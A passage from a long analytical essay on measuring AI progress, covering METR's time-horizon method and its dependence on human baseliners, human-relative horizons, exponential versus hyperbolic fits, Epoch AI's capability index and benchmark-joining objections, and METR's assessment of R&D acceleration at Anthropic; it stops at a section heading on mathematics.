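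Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR says baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and that counting failures would increase the measured lengths. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would also increase them by about 25%.

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how such choices affect the final results. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including the uncertainty about human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

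These corrections have a fairly small effect on milestone dates. If horizons double every 3.6 months, adding 28% to 47% to every horizon moves a milestone one to two months earlier, and a factor of 2.3 shifts it by a little over four months. The difference between contractors and maintainers therefore affects the estimated date for reaching a given task length more than METR's choice of average does.

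ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias the available data could not rule out. This could change the doubling time. Suppose typical people did the one-hour tasks, but people twice as fast did the 16-hour tasks. A typical person would then have needed 32 hours for the long tasks. A model whose horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 on METR's scale, which is four doublings, would have risen from 1 hour to 32 in a typical person's hours, which is five. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 2.9 months, and METR would be understating the pace of progress.

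Estimated times could make progress look faster or slower than it is. If the estimates for all the longest tasks were double the true times, a measured rise from 4 hours to 32 might really be a rise from 4 to 16, or two doublings instead of three. The true doubling time for that stretch would then be 50% longer than the measured one. METR acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations that Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

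According to the same note, the long-run trend is much safer because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or more than 13 doublings. One doubling too many at the top would change the average doubling time by less than a tenth. The error would be large only in a trend fitted to the last few doublings. The November figure is exposed to this problem because it depends on new tasks whose human times are mostly guesses.

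### Machines getting better or tasks getting longer?

So far, measured growth has stayed exponential regardless of which workers set the human times. But according to an argument made in August 2026, this is because of how human working time grows with difficulty, and it reveals little about how machines improve. For example, if people need one minute for a task at the first of ten difficulty levels and twice as long at each level after that, the tenth takes them about eight and a half hours. A machine that climbs one level every four months improves at a constant rate, but its time horizon doubles every four months because the time people need doubles at each level.

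When several people do the same task, their times usually spread out on a logarithmic scale, and psychologists often model a more able person as faster by a constant factor. METR's baseliner data fit this pattern reasonably well. If the pattern holds, a task's length depends on who does it. A task that took METR's baseliners two hours could have been a one-hour task with somewhat better baseliners, or a four-hour task with somewhat worse ones.

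The argument is strongest against treating the horizon as an amount of ability. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2's two seconds with GPT-5's roughly three hours and said that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". By the same reasoning, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about 12, added more ability than all previous AI research. Hardly anyone would say that of an upgrade that came after two and a half months. That reasoning would also imply that a mathematician is thousands of times better at mathematics than a schoolchild, because the child would need thousands of times as long to solve the same problem.

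The cost of labour depends on working time. An employer who pays by the hour spends eight times as much on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task, regardless of how difficult each is. METR defines a model's time horizon as the amount of continuous human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Hours are the right unit for measuring how large a piece of paid work a model can take over, and growth in that unit is exponential.

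This reply is sound, but people sometimes draw more from it than it supports. In its note, METR points out that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that machines can do, partly because failures on longer tasks may take more human effort to fix. METR adds that when OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. The value of a longer horizon also depends on whose hours the machine replaces, because a maintainer and a newcomer get very different amounts of work done in an hour.

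If each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty, a constant doubling time means steady progress in ability. A shorter doubling time means faster progress, whether the scale is human time or difficulty. The two readings differ only on whether to call the steady case exponential.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of human working time is an equal step in difficulty for machines. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

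Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the systems' underlying ability nevertheless follow METR's published horizons almost exactly once the two are on the same scale. METR's method assumes a straight line, so it smooths over the flat stretch. They suggest that the published chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense. They also warn that the relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the January set, none of which exceeded 30 hours, less than a working week.

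## What if models are compared with people's real success rates?

METR applies the same 50% success threshold to models at every task length, but its own human baseliners often did worse than that. Kwa and colleagues report that people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of 30 seconds or less, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at longer ones. METR leaves these failures out when it calculates task lengths. When it counted them and fitted the same kind of curve to people's results as to a model's, people's 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half.

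*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts the time horizon of METR's human baseliners at 98 minutes. The curve behind that estimate gives people a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. By this comparison, GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, had already overtaken the baseliners in August 2025.

Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low. METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, so the human horizon should have been around eight hours. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, so people could often earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task. Some also lacked the necessary expertise. On the seven tasks from one eight-hour set, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of those people would miss it regardless of skill.

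### Where the two curves cross

The LessWrong post proposes using these human results anyway. It defines a model's human-relative horizon as the task length at which the model's fitted success curve crosses that of METR's baseliners. On shorter tasks, the model succeeds more often than they do.

The curves become straight lines if success is written as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and task length *t*, in minutes, as a logarithm:

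log-odds of success = a + b · log2(t)

Here a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is the change in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. The slope b is negative because longer tasks are harder. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the usual horizon is at log2(t) = −a / b. The model's line meets the people's line where

a_model + b_model · log2(t) = a_human + b_human · log2(t)

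Solving for the task length gives

log2(t) = (a_model − a_human) / (b_human − b_model)

For people, a = 2.54 and b = −0.384 reproduce the 98 minutes and the 22%. For GPT-5, a = 4.05 and b = −0.571 reproduce the 137 minutes and the 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes from METR's report. The values of a differ by 1.51 and those of b by 0.187. Dividing the first difference by the second gives about 8.1, and 2^8.1 minutes is roughly four and a half hours.

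The table shows the success rates that the fitted curves imply, including those for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025.

| Task length | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% |

GPT-5 does better than people on short tasks and worse on long ones, because its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The two success rates are equal at 4.5 hours, GPT-5's human-relative horizon, where both fail almost two-thirds of the time. The horizon therefore means that METR's baseliners would be no more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks of that length, not that an employer could rely on GPT-5 for a four-hour job.

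### Doubling every two months or every seven

The post reports both horizons for the leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. If both trends continued, models would reach a human-relative horizon of one month in December 2026 and a 50% horizon of one month in November 2030.

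The post gives people a 3% chance of success on month-long tasks, which suggests that it counts a month around the clock, as about 720 hours. The human success curve gives 7% at METR's usual month of 167 working hours. Using the working month would move the two forecasts to about August 2026 and September 2029, still more than three years apart.

Most of the difference in speed comes from how the horizon is defined. Suppose that every model has GPT-5's slope and that models improve only by raising a. Doubling the usual horizon then takes an increase of 0.571 in a, while doubling the human-relative horizon takes 0.187. The human-relative horizon therefore grows three times as fast, and a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 2.2 months, even though the models are the same and improve steadily. This happens because the people's line also slopes downwards, nearly parallel to the models' line,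 so a small upward shift in the models' line moves the point where they meet a long way.

Growth is faster still if the slopes converge. In the next table, the model's lead in *a* stays at 1.5 while its slope approaches the people's slope in equal steps.

| Difference in slope | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 hours |
| 0.15 | 17 hours |
| 0.10 | 546 hours |
| 0.05 | about 2,000 years |
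| 0 | no limit |

When the slopes match, the lines are parallel, and a model that starts ahead stays ahead at every length. The post therefore expects hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Reaching infinity only means that the model has overtaken a particular group of people at all lengths. A chart of the slopes themselves would show nothing unusual on that date.

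The statistical support is weaker than the theory. The post compared exponential and hyperbolic curves using a criterion that penalises the hyperbola for having an extra parameter. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon, while the exponential was slightly ahead for the usual horizon, with 55%. But the post left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because METR had tested them differently, and warns that the result changes with the choice of models. The slopes had also improved erratically. Extending their trend directly suggested that models would match people's slope in about 2029, roughly three years later than the date implied by the hyperbola fitted to the horizons.

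Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt that the differences in slope mean much. They compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with a version that fits one slope for all models. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared-slope version better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. If models do share a slope, the human-relative horizon grows exponentially, as in the calculation with GPT-5's slope, and no single model can make it jump to infinity.

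### From 444 billion minutes to 36

Claude Opus 4.5 showed such a leap late in the analysis. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's slope was −0.40, almost the same as the human slope of −0.38, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was −0.58.

The 444-billion-minute horizon is not a literal estimate, and the post doesn't present it as one. At that length, the curves predict about one success in 200,000 attempts for both Opus 4.5 and the baseliners. The estimate also depends on differences far too small to measure. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of −0.42, its predicted success rate would change by less than one percentage point at every length METR tests, but its human-relative horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to about 35 million.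 With a slope of −0.38, the human-relative horizon would have no upper limit.

Failures on easy tasks can lengthen this horizon, as they can the usual one, but by far more. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 96.1% of one-minute tasks instead of the 96.5% its curve implies, and its success rate at 16 hours were unchanged, the crossing would be billions of times further away. This is a practical concern because Opus 4.5 was in fact somewhat less reliable than its predecessors on short tasks. METR also had few tasks from which to estimate the slope. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025.

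The choice of people matters just as much. The post includes a comparison with a hypothetical group that does no better than METR's baseliners on one-minute tasks but solves half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of 22%. Against this group, Opus 4.5's horizon was 35.9 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. Roughly doubling people's success on the longest tasks cut Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of 12 billion and reversed the order of the two models. If people had the eight-hour horizon that METR expected from its payment terms, Opus 4.5 would be ahead of them on tasks of up to about 85 minutes.

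Better-motivated people would probably do better on short tasks too, which can make the formula misleading. If people solved 99% of one-minute tasks and half of 16-hour tasks, their line would start above Opus 4.5's and fall more steeply. The formula would put the crossing at about three million minutes, or six years, which would look like an enormous horizon for the model even though the people would be ahead on everything shorter. The measure makes sense only if the model is ahead on short tasks.

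In reply to a commenter, the post's author said the claim was that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's existing baseliners, not that it was as good as human programmers. That claim is reasonable given the table of success rates above. Opus 4.5 was 11 points ahead of the baseliners at 16 hours, and this lead doesn't depend on where the lines would eventually meet.

### When would models pass people at every length?

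Before the Opus 4.5 result, the post used the hyperbola to forecast when models would be more reliable than people on tasks of any length. It gave one date for METR's baseliners and two for stronger hypothetical groups, again with no improvement on one-minute tasks. As a rough check against what METR has measured since, the final column shows how far a model with a 40-hour horizon would stay ahead of each group. This assumes that the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as was typical of the models in METR's 2025 paper.

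| People's success at 16 hours | Forecast date for passing them at every length | A model with a 40-hour horizon is ahead up to |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 2 September 2026 | about 13,000 hours |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 28 December 2026 | about 80 hours |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 16 April 2027 | about 7 hours |

Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week. A lead over METR's baseliners on tasks of up to 13,000 hours, more than six working years, is effectively a lead at every length. The first forecast therefore came true on time, or nine months early if Opus 4.5's nearly parallel line counts.

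The later dates look too early. A model like GPT-6 Astra would lose its advantage over the middle group on tasks of more than two working weeks, and over the strongest group at some length under a working day. For models to pass the strongest group at every length by April, their success rates would have to fall almost as slowly as that group's do when tasks get longer. A longer horizon alone would not be enough. If the horizon doubled once more, to 80 hours, and the slope stayed the same, the model would match the group's 80% success rate on 16-hour tasks but solve only 64% of 40-hour tasks, compared with the group's 77%.

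This check is approximate because METR's November tasks differ from those the baseliners attempted, and GPT-6 Astra's slope may not be typical. Still, the post was right that its slower forecast, based on the usual horizon, was a poor guide. At 6.8 months per doubling, the trend that reached 720 hours in November 2030 would have reached 40 hours in mid-2028, but models got there nearly two years earlier. However, showing this did not require replacing the usual measure, because its doubling time had itself shortened to 3.6 months.

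"Every length" covers only tasks that a program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Comparing models with a stronger group of people makes a difference here too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

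### Must the time horizon become infinite?

A related argument concerns METR's usual horizon. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumed that horizons would grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity at a finite date. The reasoning starts from the intuition that capable people can take on projects of any length. A system that could do everything they can would then have no longest task. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon".

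The conclusion follows if the starting point is right, but it doesn't establish a date. Horizons could double at a constant rate for another decade, with doublings getting faster only at the end. Even if doublings are already getting faster, a small difference in how quickly they shorten changes the date greatly. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, they take 80 months.

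The starting point is also disputed, because people's success rates fall with task length too. If they keep falling as METR's fitted curve suggests, a system exactly as good as METR's baseliners would have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes rather than an infinite one. The usual horizon becomes infinite only if the slope reaches zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder than shorter ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that AI 2027's assumption fits the human-relative horizon much better, because the model's slope then only has to match people's.

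How far people's success rates really fall on longer tasks is an open question. METR's curve is weak evidence about month-long projects, because nobody in its sample worked on a task for close to a month. One commenter on the post asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance at a year-long task, and whether that person would still fail if given ten years. Much of what METR recorded as failure was people running out of patience or time, and an employer can often fix that by extending the deadline. But the reply in the post is that tasks can be long for different reasons. Most competent people can get through a long series of routine steps, while a proof that took an expert a year may be beyond most other mathematicians however long they try. The infinite-horizon argument is therefore convincing for routine work but doubtful for work as difficult as the proof.

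Early results fell short of AI 2027's curve. In the discussion of GPT-5's results that tdo started, one reader noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was about 27 minutes, roughly a ninth of the predicted length. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, it is about eight hours. In that case, models have since passed four hours, probably less than a year late.

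A few years of data cannot settle which shape is right, because the curves stay close together at first and then separate quickly. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings (a 32-fold increase in the horizon) take 20 months at a constant pace, 18 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, and 16 months if each takes 10% less. These dates differ by less than four months, a gap that the uncertainty about a single model's horizon can easily hide.

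METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed newer results, up to GPT-5.2, and found that a steady exponential, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well. But their forecasts differed widely. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and one of the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029, while the levelling curve almost never did.

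Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The method starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it using the data, but the range barely changed. METR's results therefore contained almost no information about when such a date might come, or whether it would come at all. A METR researcher replied that including older models, back to GPT-2, would favour an exponential or a slightly faster curve. Moss added them and got much the same result.

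Even if horizons never become infinite, their growth could speed up because AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. Kwa and colleagues list this among the most likely reasons for a faster trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment from November 2026, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule, although horizons had fallen behind the scenario's curve.

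## Has AI progress accelerated, or has the scale changed?

AI progress has accelerated if recent gains are larger than earlier gains over the same length of time. Comparing gains requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, and both are rises of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, because the conversion only multiplies by one fixed number and adds another. A league table gives only an order, so any rescaling that keeps the order is equally valid, even if it makes equal gains unequal. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the models in the same order but turns equal yearly gains into gains of 3, 5 and 7. Taking square roots also keeps the order, but makes progress appear to slow down.

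If x is a model's true ability and the measured score is y = f(x), the acceleration of the score is

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

where x′ is the speed at which ability grows and x″ is its acceleration. The term with x″ is real acceleration. The other term comes from the curvature of the scale, and it disappears only if f is a straight line. A sudden bend is harder to blame on the scale than a gradual one, because the scale would have to change abruptly at exactly the level that models had reached on that date.

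### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Others allowed one break, steepened gradually or followed a hyperbola. One used separate lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini.

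A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It first fitted each curve to only the early results and measured its error on the next six months of results, then added the next result and repeated. It also tried filling in values for the days between releases, so that a developer who released models more often would not seem to be progressing faster.

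On three of the four measures, the accelerating curves predicted better than the single line. The pair of lines did best overall. It shows a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study does not establish a precise rate. The test also still involves some hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to start a new line for reasoning models.

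WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, a setting developers have not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

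An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, estimated that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before the trend steepened and 15.5 points a year afterward. The ratio of the two rates is 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The same method gave a smaller speed-up for METR's time horizons, 40% in October 2024. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rise in the ECI at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

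The earlier analysis dated the ECI's bend to April 2024, and even the late end of its interval, in August, comes before the first reasoning models. This apparent conflict with the explanation probably comes from the method, which forced the two lines to meet. In the September update, the reasoning line starts almost five points above the other one, and a fit that joins the lines must spread that jump over the preceding months. The two lines in the update cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so we should expect an early break date even if nothing changed until September.

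### Did the choice of people cause the bend?

Only METR's horizon depends on human performance, because it uses the time people need for each task. Epoch AI estimates the ECI from models' scores and sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The mathematics index and WeirdML count correct results. People wrote the questions, but the calculation doesn't use human scores or working times.

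The human reference point therefore cannot explain why the ECI and the mathematics index started rising faster in 2024. It probably doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's horizon either, since timing uniformly faster people would shift that line without making it steeper. The two main remaining explanations are that models started to improve faster, or that something about the tests changed at about the same time.

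### Where old tests meet new ones

*General capability*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that the tests themselves are a serious possible cause of the apparent acceleration. (The earlier argument about human working time and difficulty comes from the same essay.) Lewis starts from the claim that benchmark scores can safely be used only to rank models. If one model gets 60% on a mathematics test and another gets 40%, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that it is 50% better.

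The ECI turns scores into distances by assuming that each benchmark follows a logistic curve. On a benchmark of standard steepness, that assumption makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% count as two. The researchers who devised the method also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The step from 73% to 96% is the same size as the step from 50% to 73% on the straight line, but more than twice as large on the logistic curve.

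Lewis grants that swapping curves would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave the overall pattern unchanged. The larger worry is how the index links different tests. Benchmark designers write tests to suit the models of the day, so old tests are easy and new ones are hard, and the index can cover a wide range only by linking them. If a steadily growing plant were measured with two rulers laid end to end, and the marks on the upper ruler were too close together, the plant would seem to speed up as it passed the join.

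Lewis found that benchmarks in the ECI's data released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch AI's method allows for this by estimating a steepness for each benchmark, but the correction is only right if all benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape. The newer benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding many of them to an index gives more weight to what reasoning models do well, at the same time as those models are being released.

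METR's task set similarly joins two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks made of many such actions. As with all-or-nothing marking, a rise from 80% to 90% on a single action raises the chance of getting ten in a row right from 11% to 35%. In log-odds, the improvement is 0.8 on the short task and 1.5 on the long one. A model that improves steadily could therefore seem to speed up as it moves from short tasks to long ones. If so, METR's horizon and the ECI would not be independent evidence of a speed-up, because both switched to tests that are more sensitive to improvement at about the same stage.

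Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer tests would also look sharper if the index were working correctly and had accounted for the difference. They might look sharper because most of the models tested are recent and score near the maximum on older tests. Lewis did not recalculate the index with only old or only new benchmarks, which would have been a more direct check.

### Testing the objection

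WeirdML fits Lewis's account well, since it is a single test with no join and shows no bend. But it also fits Epoch AI's account, because developers had not trained models for WeirdML's restrictions. The mathematics index doesn't settle the question either, because only one of its main components is older than 2024, and that one is 30% to 40% less sharp than the others. Lewis thinks the bend in this index looks smaller than the ECI's, as the objection would predict, but this is a judgement by eye.

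METR's January 2026 revision shows that changing the tests can alter the measured pace of progress. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the same models since 2023 seemed to progress 26% faster on the new task set than on the old one. This difference is more than half the size of the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI had found in the horizons, but the revision cannot have produced that speed-up, because Epoch AI used the old task set.

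The date of the estimated bend also fits poorly with the idea that the join between METR's short and long tasks explains it. Lewis places the join at an average score of about 25%. In the data behind Epoch AI's earlier analysis, o1-preview already had a score of 49% and a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024, a month before the bend. The leading models had therefore moved past the short tasks well before progress seemed to speed up.

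Comparing developers gives a better test. If the scale stretches at a certain level, every developer's line should steepen when it reaches that level. If progress itself changed, each line should steepen when that developer changed its methods. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's models did not change that year, but it roughly doubled in late 2025.

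The scores that Epoch AI published in September support this. OpenAI's models gained about three ECI points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, ending at 129. Anthropic's models went from 126.5 to 130 in under four months. Both gains were in the same range of the scale, so the scale cannot explain the large difference in speed.

The same thing happened higher on the scale. OpenAI's best models gained about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, which scores 150, and about 17 a year from there to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's gained about 14 a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, which also scores 150, and about 23 a year from there to Claude Fable 5. If the scale were stretched above 150, both companies' rates should have risen by a similar proportion. These rates depend on a few models, whose scores are each uncertain by several points, but the difference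 between the companies is large.

This comparison does not rule out that newer tests favour reasoning models, since OpenAI adopted that approach first and would have benefited first. If they do, the improvement in reasoning is still real, but the index overstates it. The most plausible reading is that progress in mathematics and programming did speed up in 2024, though the joined tests may have exaggerated the increase. Epoch AI's September update repeats the original finding without addressing Lewis's objection.

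On a scale without joins, built from tests that all separated models equally sharply, equal steps would represent equal changes in the odds of answering test questions correctly. We still wouldn't know how those odds relate to ability at mathematics or research. People's impressions are no guide to the right scale either. The paper behind the ECI estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier one.

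### Eighteen dimensions and a schoolchild

Another approach is to define the levels of a scale in advance by describing what a question demands. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) does this for 18 dimensions, such as spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. On most of the knowledge dimensions, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and people broadly agreed with a sample of its ratings. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other dimension. Adding new models can change existing scores on the ECI but not on ADeLe.

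When researchers plotted 21 language models by release date, the best scores rose in nearly straight lines on almost every dimension, with no sign of speeding up or slowing down. The Volume dimension measures how long a competent person would need to complete a task. Each level above the lowest represents about ten times as much working time as the one before, so a straight line on this scale means exponential growth in hours, which METR also found.

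The result gives Lewis some support, because the bend is missing on a scale that nobody fitted to the models' results. But it is weak evidence against a speed-up. The researchers fitted only straight lines, which cannot show a bend, and judged them by how well they matched the data, which included no Claude models. No question was above level 5, which the best models had passed on every dimension, so their scores depended on how reliably they answered questions well within their ability. That could hide faster progress at the top. The written levels are also not an interval scale, because nobody has shown that the step from elementary to middle school knowledge is the same size as the step from undergraduate to graduate knowledge.

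The researchers also placed school pupils on these scales, using 183 questions that 13- and 14-year-olds had answered in TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test. They imagined a pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails the rest, roughly someone in the top fifth. Language models passed this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions where a comparison was possible. Using a graduate as the reference point instead would change only the date when the models passed it.

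### Anthropic's unreleased models

In 2026 the debate turned to whether AI progress had accelerated again. That spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Claude Mythos looked like a leap, but it was a single model, and the cause might have been an unusually large increase in training computing power that Anthropic could not sustain.

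METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, including interviews with Anthropic's staff and internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. Its central estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled since October 2025, and Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR also confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

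The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. No human score sets its units, so this acceleration does not come from a change of human reference point. But Lewis's objection about joined tests applies to the AECI at least as strongly as to the public index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most are Anthropic's own benchmarks, and few results link them to Epoch AI's data, so outsiders cannot check whether the newer tests are sharper than the older ones.

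METR also relied on evidence other than this index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report that METR warned the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Incomplete records of Anthropic's earlier progress might also have made the recent gain look larger. Even the lower end of the 1.3 to 3 range is an acceleration.

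Including unreleased models changes the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. A jump and a steeper slope look alike for a while. If models had been gaining 15 points a year, a sudden 10-point gain followed by the old rate would add 20 points in eight months, as would doubling the rate to 30 points a year. After 14 months, the jump would have added 27.5 points and the doubled rate 35. Anthropic's unreleased models add later points that lie above the line for a one-off jump. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

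The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, and mixing internal and public models could exaggerate it, because developers have models in-house before the public gets them. If internal models ran three months ahead of public ones, a chart that used release dates for the earlier years and internal dates for the latest year would show 15 months of progress in 12, making steady progress look 25% faster. That would more than account for the difference between the two estimates, but not for the 1.7 itself.

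Unreleased models' lead over public ones may be shorter than that. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds two unreleased models plotted on the same dates as public ones. The unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year. The post shows that a large jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. On that reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's central estimate.

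The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. A rival explanation from nostalgebraist is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, which got it in 2024. Each company would then have doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry as a whole would not have doubled its pace twice.

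The public index is consistent with that up to August 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models had advanced along a straight line since September 2024, and in mid-August the highest score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, two points below the line. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and its pace did not pick up until the end of that year, so the late-arrival explanation works only if the benefit came from scaling up the training rather than from adopting it. The redacted evidence and the next few models might help show whether it did. If Anthropic was only catching up, it should settle into a new constant pace, but if its models are increasingly speeding up its own research, it should keep getting faster.

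## What happens when the bar is the best work people have ever done?

In mathematics, researchers have tested AI on contest problems, on problems that only a few specialists can answer, and on problems that nobody had solved. By 2025, models had little room left to improve on contest problems. On the hardest specialist problems, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in the 14 months to September 2026. AI had solved none of the famous open problems by the end of 2025, but it solved dozens of them in the next six months.

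### Contest problems run out

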